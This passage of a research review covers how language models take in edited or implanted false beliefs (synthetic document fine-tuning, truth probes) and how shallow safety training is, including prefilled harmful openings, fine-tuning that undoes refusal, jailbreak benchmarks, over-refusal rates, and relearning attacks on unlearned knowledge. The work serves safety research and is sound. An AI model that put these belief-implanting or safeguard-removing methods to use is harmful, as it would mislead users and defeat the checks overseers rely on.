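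Another problem comes from what they call complete corrigibility, the wish to be able to change any belief. The best stress test of an editor would be to change a deeply entrenched belief, such as that the moon is made of rock. But if the new belief is that the moon is made of cheese, nobody can say whether the model should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Without known correct answers to such questions, the hardest edits are also the most difficult to evaluate.

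It is also unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model suggests that a language model simulates many authors. If so, it may have no single set of beliefs, and an edit could change what one simulated author believes without changing the others. Hase and colleagues think that training for truthful answers pushes a model towards one coherent view, but nobody knows how far.

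A model may never have learned how to revise its beliefs, and this seems to me the hardest problem to engineer away. Its pretraining text doesn't change, so predicting that text never requires the model to take in news and work out what follows. It's therefore unclear why a few gradient steps towards a new sentence would produce anything like rational revision. Hase and colleagues mention one piece of contrary evidence, an experiment by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models sometimes learned more from data that had proved reliable.

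The standard tests also have faults. Nearly all of them replace a true answer with a false one, although earlier work found that correcting a model's mistakes is harder than injecting falsehoods. One popular dataset accepts only "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, while a Google search lists 13 professions.

### A test against an ideal reasoner

Tests of ripple effects check whether the consequences of an edit follow. For example, a model edited to reflect that someone has moved to Paris should also output that she lives in France. Roi Cohen and colleagues, among others, found that such consequences often don't follow in pretrained models. Those tests cover consequences that are certain. Hase and colleagues wanted to include ones that are only probable, so they built a small world in which the right probabilities can be calculated.

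They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made some properties depend on others. Where someone studied affects what job she is likely to have, for example, and her place of birth affects her citizenship. They trained a model with 83 million weights on the sentences until it had memorised over 90 per cent of 100,000 facts. Alongside it they fitted a Bayesian reasoner that counts how often each sentence occurs. To predict the job of a person $s$, the reasoner averages over the places where she may have studied:

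$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\,p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

where $r_u$ is the relation "educated at", $r_d$ is "occupation", and $o_u$ and $o_d$ are particular schools and jobs. An edit counts as a batch of new observations, 1,000 of them in one version. The reasoner's new probabilities then serve as the answer key. To edit the language model, Hase and colleagues trained a rank-one adapter on the same kind of matrix that ROME changes, a method that others had found competitive with ROME.

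In one case they taught the model that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. That should have changed her most likely job in this world from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the university but didn't update the job. It didn't even accept the same sentence with "is true" added at the end.

Overall, the edited model reproduced the edited facts 100 per cent of the time, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, accuracy on that question fell from 97 per cent before the edit to 1 per cent after it. The average gap between the model's probability and the reasoner's rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

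I doubt that the edit alone explains this result. A model can memorise each person's job separately without learning that jobs depend on schools. It would then be like Abe, who had no principle connecting Ms Smith's vote to her party's position and so was right, given what he believed, to keep one belief when he lost the other. The small model also handled "is true" and "not" badly before the edit, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better. They have shown, though, that changing one sentence doesn't give a model the connections it would need to update related beliefs.

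### Teaching a false fact with documents

An isolated sentence may provide too little context, so synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) supplies more. It trains a model on thousands of generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true and are written in the style of pretraining text. Slocum and colleagues start with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. A language model then proposes document types, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. The standard recipe uses 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly \$80 per claim.

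The researchers begin each document with a short tag, which they exclude from the loss, and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these refinements, the model starts mentioning the new fact in unrelated conversations.

The documents work mostly because they are varied. When Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. Whether the documents cited real experts, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference, which is evidence against the idea that models weigh their sources as a careful reader would.

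They wanted to know whether the model believes the claim or merely repeats it, and defined belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one from pretraining. It has three parts:

- generality, which is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that only touch on it;
- robustness, which is whether the fact survives scrutiny and argument;
- internal representation, which is whether the model's activations treat the fact like a true one.

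The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared SDF with two alternatives, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the best. For AlphaEdit, they broke the long description of each fact into single-sentence edits. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

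To test generality, they used tasks like the earlier smart-oven code and kitchen safety rules. They also asked for estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Models trained with SDF or given a persuasive prompt generally used 450°F in such tasks, although both methods worked less well for the most implausible facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a fact without its consequences, and making more edits per claim didn't help. In fairness, its format suits "the capital of France is Rome" far better than a story with several connected parts.

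### Arguing with the model

Prompting did well until the false belief was challenged. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the belief. Most SDF models kept it, and some tried to persuade the second model, citing details from the invented world.

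More reasoning did little to weaken the implanted beliefs either. In Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, the researchers varied the amount of reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens and told the model to look for contradictions. The model switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one transcript, its reasoning discussed the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

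This could mean that the model holds the belief deeply, or that nobody has trained models to doubt what they believe. Slocum and colleagues raise the second possibility. Larger models held the implanted facts at least as firmly as smaller ones, but a future model that had learned to check its beliefs might behave differently.

The transcript also shows that the model retains the old temperature, since it can state it and even attribute it to other people. None of these tests measures how much training it would take to make the model *assert* 350°F again, so we can't tell from them whether the new belief is an overlay or a replacement. The evidence is clearer for one of the least plausible facts, an inverse cube law of gravity. A model that had learned this law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A change of prompt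 restored the old belief without any training, so the new law was at most an overlay.

### Looking for belief inside the model

A model might learn to act as if something were true while still representing it as false. To look for this, researchers use truth probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations $a$ for a statement and returns a probability that the statement is true:

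$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top a + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to statements whose truth they know. Slocum and colleagues fitted theirs to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed only if the probe called it true *and* called the original fact false. Most facts passed with both SDF and prompting, except for the most implausible ones.

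But prompted models abandon their facts under pressure, so passing this test can't be enough for belief. In a stricter version, the researchers trained the probe to catch the implants. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more facts in the test without implanting them. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics to separate true from false, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. They included the true implants so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising facts that came from synthetic documents.

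This probe identified most of the false facts. It missed only plausible ones implanted with SDF, including every event dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five false events from shortly before. These facts were the closest to pure additions.

Detecting an edited belief with a probe doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that their probe had partly learned to detect hypothetical scenarios and how normal a statement sounded. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

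### Why implausible facts stay brittle

Across all these tests, the claims that conflicted most with the model's earlier training were the hardest to implant. To see how well they could predict this, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before training. This probability explained around 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most measures. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this less well.

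Implausible facts also needed more distinct documents. For plausible facts, a few thousand documents repeated many times worked about as well as 40,000 different ones. For one implausible fact, using the smaller set lowered belief from 80 to 50 per cent. When every document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and false, the model still came to believe the plausible facts almost as well as before, but the implausible ones less so.

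This looks like entrenchment, but it only partly matches AGM. An AGM reasoner told that gravity follows an inverse cube law would accept it and give up enough old beliefs to remove the conflict. An SDF model accepts the law in many contexts but seems to keep most of the physics that contradicts it. Forty thousand documents about gravity are few compared with all the pretraining text on orbits, tides and satellites. When a prompt leads the model to reason from first principles, it uses the physics from that text, which implies the old law. On this reading, the belief is brittle because the model has added the new claim without giving up the beliefs that imply its opposite. The model has no such network of beliefs contradicting a false report about a golfer.

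Another explanation is that a claim the model considers very improbable needs a larger change in log-odds, so the same amount of training may not be enough. The two explanations are hard to separate because well-connected facts are usually also facts that the model is sure of. One test would be to train the model on a false birthday for a celebrity, contradicting a fact that it has seen thousands of times but that supports no other beliefs. If the model learned the false date easily and retained it, that would indicate that connections matter more than confidence.

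Implantation also failed completely when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats in which the system prompt told it to pretend that the facts were true. Without the prompt, the model believed none of them, not even the plausible ones. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role, while its usual truthful character stayed the same. In the terms used here, the model had learned when to express a belief but hadn't revised one.

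### Neighbouring beliefs

Implanting a belief should change related beliefs and, ideally, nothing else. A small experiment on two Llama 3 models found that related beliefs did not reliably change and unrelated ones did not reliably stay the same. It trained the models on documents supporting three very implausible facts and measured the change with a truth probe. After training on false baking advice, the 8-billion-weight model's average probability for the false claims rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but its probability for related claims, which should also have become more likely, fell by 0.02. In the 3-billion-weight model, the probability for related claims rose by 0.27, but the probability for some unrelated claims rose too. Related claims that started out very improbable tended to rise most, so a confident probe reading didn't mean that a belief was hard to change.

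The training also narrowed the gap in average probability between obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the larger model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral or truthful conversations did not change it, but training on mathematics cut it to 0.75. False content in the training may therefore not be the cause, since a change of subject matter could be enough.

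Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found similar damage in Qwen3-8B. They measured how much more likely a model was to call real things real than to call invented things, such as the Ondari River, real. Ordinary SDF on a single fact reduced that difference.

Their own method avoids most of this damage. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, and put each document's fact in a tag at the start of the prompt so that the model would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. They then tested it on false facts it had never seen. After training on 10,000 facts, the model answered 86 per cent of simple questions in line with the tagged fact and without mentioning the tag, up from 9 per cent for the original model. But when directly argued with, it abandoned the tagged fact more often than an ordinary SDF model did.

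They also examined the model's intermediate activations with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates them into words. When the original model processed a false fact, words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words hardly appeared in the newly trained model, where the tagged falsehood looked much like a true fact.

Yet this model had never learned the fact in its weights. The belief disappears when the tag is removed, because the researchers also trained the model to answer as before when the tag was empty or missing. A belief can therefore look genuine in a model's internal representations and still depend entirely on a line in the prompt. Probes and lenses show how a model represents a claim in the context being tested, but they can't show whether the old belief is gone or would return under a different prompt.

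## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests late, with little data, after pretraining on text that contains plenty of harmful material. Many researchers call the result shallow. The superficial alignment hypothesis, on which later training mostly teaches format, is the broadest version of this idea. But researchers who call safety training shallow may mean any of four things:

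- it changes only the first few tokens of a reply;
- it changes few weights, or works through few directions in the model's activations;
- it leaves the underlying abilities as they were;
- it doesn't carry over to requests unlike those in the training data.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, training could make a model refuse every harmful request anyone thinks of by changing only the first words of its responses. It could also change every weight slightly without removing any of the model's abilities.

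### The first words of a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use "shallow" in the sense of tokens. They compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the safety-trained chat versions. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, and measured how differently the two versions predict the token at each position $k$ of the answer:

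$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

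Nearly all refusals begin the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of its replies to harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made base models, which have had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. The base models had learned from ordinary text what usually follows an apology. Safety training could therefore succeed largely by making the apology more likely, which would mean selecting a response the model could already give.

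The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering the probability that the model starts one, without changing the probability that it continues one already started. Standard methods do little to lower the second probability. People who write example responses don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model soon opens all its replies to such requests with a refusal, so training rarely penalises what it would have written after a different opening. This leaves the model vulnerable when a reply already begins with harmful text. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0 per cent.

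To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues wrote replies that begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They fine-tuned the chat model on 256 of these along with ordinary instructions. The two failure rates dropped to 2.8 and 4.5 per cent, and the divergence from the base model rose at later positions. General helpfulness fell only slightly, with the model's win rate against a reference model going from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the training.

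How far into a reply the effect of safety training extends therefore depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with preference optimization. A staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as ordinary DPO did, and the difference was nearly as large between tokens 20 and 100 of the reply.

A model can also recognize harm deep into a reply even if safety fine-tuning changed its output only shallowly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn partway through a reply and examined the model's internal state at that point. The later the tokens were inserted, the more clearly that state distinguished harmful content from harmless content. A model can apparently continue writing an answer that it internally represents as harmful.

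"Few tokens" can also refer to vocabulary instead of position. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identifies the tokens that safety training makes more probable in replies to harmful requests. The top ten for Qwen2.5-7B include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Making the top 50 more likely throughout the reply cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent, whereas 50 random tokens made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour depends strongly on these tokens. Their other result supports this less well, because harmful answers rose only to 41.5 per cent when the model couldn't use any of the 50. The tokens seem to be enough to produce a refusal, but the model can often avoid a harmful answer without them.

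### One direction, different circuits

Refusal at first looked equally simple inside the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction in the activations largely controlled whether a model refused. The study covered 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights.

Two later findings, both summarised in *Minionese* (2026), complicate this. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful when it complies.

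Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to answer questions that lack necessary information, and to do things a model can't do. The directions for these kinds of refusal had typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly distinct. Yet strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected *how* the model refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification. Without the safety direction, the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests unsuitable for reasons other than safety. So one direction can control refusal even though it doesn't contain everything the model uses to refuse.

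What changes inside the model also depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse, each in three ways: plain SFT, SFT on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimization. To find the components that cause a refusal, they swapped internal states between runs on harmful and harmless prompts, much as Meng and colleagues did to locate facts.

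In all three models, SFT and ORPO produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one from training on reasoning. The components that most affected refusal also varied. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after SFT, and it worked against refusal. After training on reasoning, one late MLP dominated and promoted refusal, while after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread the effect evenly over many components. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under every method. How much refusal depends on a few components therefore varies with the model and the training method.

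Because ORPO needs pairs of responses, Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 used for the other methods. Some of ORPO's effects may therefore come from the data, although they present the comparison as one in which only the training objective varies. Their measurements are also somewhat noisy. Between two runs of the same Gemma model, 7 per cent of the harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

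Models that refuse equally often may still differ inside. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six models that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining. After the same SFT, their refusal rates were within a few points of each other. The same DPO then widened the differences between them, and the F-statistic, which compares the variation between models with the variation between repeated runs, rose from 3.3 to 16.4. Similarly, Abe and Bob agreed about Ms Smith's vote until they received new information.

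### A wrapper over an old ability

Neither tokens nor directions settle whether training removes what a model could do before. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this with tasks simple enough to check. In one, they trained a small model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. The letter was nearly always *a*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every answer right without learning to count *b* at all:

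$$\text{answer} = g(f(x)), \qquad f(x) = \text{number of } a\text{'s}, \qquad g(n) = n + 1$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper, a small transformation on top of a surviving ability $f$. With a low learning rate, the model learned a wrapper. It failed on strings where the shortcut didn't hold, and a probe could still recover the number of *a*'s from its activations. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make it count *a*'s again.

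They also retrained the models on the old task and compared them with a control that had not learned it, as the definition of an overlay requires. The fine-tuned models counted *a* perfectly again after at most about 3,000 steps, and often after fewer than 1,000. The control needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The old ability took less training to restore than to teach, so the change was an overlay, although the slowest case needed only about a third fewer steps than the control.

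In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues trained small models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for one method of removing twists and for a control model pretrained without any.

| Steps of training on twists | Twists removed by fine-tuning | No twists in pretraining |
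|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 56 | 31 |
| 300 | 69 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 75 | 81 |

Both models started at 12 per cent, but the one that had once been able to write twists improved much faster. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each came from about 16 stories. Any single figure could therefore easily be off by ten points. The training loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

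When the learning rate was higher and the data offered no shortcut, fine-tuning changed the model's original method of counting. A model tends to learn a wrapper when a small correction to an old ability is enough to fit the new data. Safety training may often be like that, since a model can learn to refuse questions about bombs without forgetting what it knows about them.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for something similar in GPT-2 medium, which they trained with DPO to avoid obscene and abusive language. An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons:

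$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and $\sigma$ is a function that stays near zero unless the input $x$ matches the key. Some values push the model towards obscene words. DPO cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 through many tiny changes in earlier layers, which shifted $x$ so that it matched the toxic keys less often. The toxic values and their keys hardly changed, and every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Adjusting only seven of the toxic components brought the score back to 0.458.

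That account was incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the study on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set the most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons came to contribute less to toxicity and the rest more, with a net reduction.

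Lee and colleagues' main point still holds after the correction, because the weights that store toxic language barely changed in any of the four models. But whereas Jain and colleagues' wrapper sat in a handful of neurons, DPO made very small changes almost everywhere in the model. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is because DPO's loss, unlike that of ordinary fine-tuning, includes a term that penalises departures from the original model.

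The image of a layer on top doesn't always fit, either. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained small models on two copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one. The refusal used the components that had mattered most for copying, rather than a separate change near the output. This seems to have made models whose pretraining had balanced the two tasks refuse the other task as well. Reusing a component for refusal doesn't necessarily destroy its old function, but it does mean that the refusal can't be removed like a layer to recover the original model.

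### A hundred harmless examples

If safety training only hides the earlier behaviour, further training could bring it back by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on three ordinary tasks and then tested them on harmful requests. Before this fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5 per cent of the requests. The figure rose to 23.4 per cent after training on summaries of conversations, 15.4 per cent after training on database queries and 3.3 per cent after training on maths problems. Gemma's rate never went above 2.9 per cent, so the damage depends heavily on the model as well as the task.

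Qi and colleagues could prevent most of it by protecting the first five tokens of each reply. Their method multiplies the gradient for the token at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\sigma$ is now the function that squeezes numbers into the range from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 1. As training makes a token more probable than it was in the original chat model, $\Delta_t$ becomes negative and the weight shrinks, and a large $\beta_t$ makes it shrink quickly. With a large $\beta_t$ at the start of the reply and a small one afterwards, Llama's rates of harmful answers stayed at or below 3.2 per cent for all three tasks. It learned to summarise and write queries almost as well as before, though its maths score reached only 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7.

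In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models extra safety training until the models answered no harmful requests in the test. Then they fine-tuned all the weights on 100 examples from Alpaca, the set of general instructions that Kaplan and colleagues also used. In the worst case, the model then answered 85.7 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 24.5 per cent when the same model was fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter. Full fine-tuning also lowered that model's score on a broad test of knowledge from 66 to 52 per cent. Knowledge still held up better than refusal. A Llama model trained on science questions fell from 90.9 to 77.4 per cent correct after the same 100 examples.

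A common explanation is gradient conflict, meaning that some harmless examples happen to push the weights against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples with the least conflict. The Llama models still answered more than half of the harmful requests. Choosing such examples usually helped, but conflict can't be the whole cause. This fits the bound on interference, which allows a large update to cause damage even when the gradients don't oppose each other.

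Guo and colleagues propose a routing explanation instead. Pretraining gives the model a representation of harmful content, safety training connects it to refusal, and fine-tuning disturbs the connection but leaves the representation in place. To find where the disturbance occurs, they estimated the Fisher matrix for each block of weights:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the desired response to request $i$. Its largest eigenvalue measures how sensitive those responses are to a change of the weights in the worst direction. In the last layer's MLP, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They also translated the model's intermediate states into words. The signal for refusing still grew through the layers after fine-tuning, but the signal for complying grew more.

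Two of their other arguments are weaker. They copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the lost preference for refusal words, and concluded that the final layer is responsible. But a model computes its next token directly from that state, so the swap would restore nearly all of the preference whichever layers were damaged. They also found that starting the reply with an apology reduced harmful answers, in one model from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent, and inferred that the model had kept what it learned about safety. Qi and colleagues got the same effect in base models with no safety training, so the reduction doesn't show that any of the safety training survived.

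The best evidence for routing is how few examples it took to restore refusal. After training on the 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Guo and colleagues did not measure how many examples a model without any safety training would need, so it isn't certain that restoring refusal took fewer examples than teaching it would.

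The return of *compliance* is more informative because none of the 100 examples contained a harmful answer. The model gave harmful answers afterwards, so it must have been able to produce them all along. This holds whether or not there is also a general pull back towards pretraining, which researchers call elasticity.

### Requests unlike the training data

A model may refuse every harmful request in its training set and still fail to refuse the same request in disguise. Nguyen and colleagues tested their models on two collections of harmful prompts. StrongREJECT includes direct requests and several standard disguises, such as role play. WildJailbreak has more varied adversarial prompts, which they treat as outside the training distribution. They also tested harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B.

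| Training | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 | 55.5 | 6.0 |
| SFT | 34.3 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7 | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 21.8 | 34.4 |

Training on reasoning removed nearly all the harmful answers on StrongREJECT but less than a fifth of them on WildJailbreak. ORPO generalised better, especially in Gemma, where it left only 3.4 per cent on WildJailbreak. All three methods made Llama refuse far more harmless prompts. The models therefore generalised poorly, both missing many disguised harmful requests and refusing many harmless ones.

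Abilities, on the other hand, can generalise further than developers want. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They taught a small model which drugs cause harmful effects such as heart failure, but removed every text that starts from the harmful effect and tells the reader which drug to use. After safety training the model refused such questions, but attacks on its prompts got the dangerous answer in 30.6 per cent of cases, and attacks on its weights in 43.2 per cent. The model had generalised from safe data about drugs' effects to choosing a drug that would cause a given harm. Removing the facts about harmful effects as well made the attacks fail almost completely, but accuracy on ordinary medical questions dropped from 73 to 54 per cent. Refusals therefore have to cover harmful answers a model can infer, as well as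 harmful material in its training data.

### Is refusal a special case?

Most of this evidence concerns refusal, which is unusual in that it has a few stock openings, usually ends the conversation, and can be triggered by a single phrase even in a base model. Honesty or a political outlook has no such phrase and must be expressed throughout a reply. Refusal could be shallow only because refusing is so easy. If so, its shallowness would be weak evidence about other values.

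This objection works well against the results on directions. Choosing between answering and declining is close to a yes-or-no decision, so it isn't surprising that one direction can change the outcome. Joad and colleagues' 11 kinds of refusal don't weaken the objection, because they are all ways of not doing what the user asked.

This argument is weaker against the results on tokens. Qi and colleagues cite Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, who found that the differences between base and chat models fade as a reply goes on, even outside safety. One reason is that the words already written constrain both models. If a reply to a question about immigration opens with "Yes, we should welcome", a base model will probably continue in favour as well. An experiment that classifies whole replies by stance could therefore record a large change in values when training had mainly changed the opening words.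 This can't be true of every value, because in a long task the decision that matters may come hundreds of steps after the opening, and some safety training does persist when models act as agents.

The results on abilities depend least on refusal. Counting letters and writing plot twists don't involve refusal, and avoiding abusive language affects word choice throughout a text, not just a stock opening. In each case the old ability survived the training that suppressed it, at least at low learning rates or under DPO. But keeping an ability doesn't mean keeping a value. A novelist can write a convincing bigot without being one, and a model that can still argue against immigration may have lost any tendency to do so unprompted. Jain and colleagues showed that suppressed abilities can be recovered with little training. A matching experiment for values would have to measure how much training it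 takes to restore a model's earlier tendency to make certain choices, compared with a control that never had that tendency.

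## Whether old dispositions are erased or can return

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model until it no longer says when the World Health Organization was founded. The weights may no longer hold the date, or the model may only have stopped producing it. The relearning test checks which by retraining the model on a small sample of related facts that it lost at the same time, such as the founding dates of other organisations. The sample leaves out the WHO's date, because training on it would teach the model the date again. If the model can then give the WHO's date, the weights probably still held it.

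The sample might, however, have made the date easier to guess, for example by showing the model that many such bodies date from the 1940s. The model should therefore be compared with one that never had the knowledge and gets the same retraining. Researchers have often measured relearning time instead, the number of training steps until the old performance returns. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this number means little without a baseline. A model that recovers in 200 steps may have kept what it knew, but a model that never had the knowledge may also need only 200 steps.

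### Retraining a model that has unlearned

Unlearning methods try to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as how to build a weapon, and keep the rest. They are the nearest thing in practice to contraction. Deeb and Roger define success exactly. Let $Y$ be the right answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning process. Then $U$ has removed the answer if and only if

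$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If it is zero, the weights after unlearning would be the same even if the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another and split them into five groups of 157. After the model has unlearned all five groups, they retrain it on four and test it on the fifth. They compare the result with the original model after the same retraining:

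$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods, mainly to Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference raises the loss on the facts to be forgotten and lowers it on other text. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the unwanted topic. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They focused on settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 per cent.

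For facts from pretraining, such as the years of twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every unlearning method. Most of the knowledge survived, though the recovery rate slightly overstates how much, because the questions had four options and a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter right. If the original model scored 80 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 70 per cent, which is 83 per cent of the way from guessing to the original score. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened unlearning with RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, retraining still recovered many of the dates.

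They got a different result for facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. They invented people with random birth years, taught the model those years, and then tried to remove that knowledge. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. A control model that had never learned the birth years scored at most 31.2 per cent after retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, a model that had lost every one would therefore have a recovery rate of about 31 per cent, so the other two methods left little that the test could detect.

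Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If values behaved the same way, a developer could easily erase what a model learned in fine-tuning but would struggle to erase what it learned in pretraining. One set of invented birthdays is weak evidence for that conclusion, partly because birth years are so unlike values.

A failed recovery doesn't prove that the information is gone. If each fact were hidden in a different part of a model's weights, recovering some would not recover the others. Deeb and Roger built a difficult case to see how much this matters. They taught a model birth years using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and made the second half suppress some of the birth years while keeping others. Accuracy on the suppressed birth years fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on a sample brought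 it back to 83. Retraining can therefore uncover fairly selective hiding, at least when the hiding is artificial.

### What contraction would require

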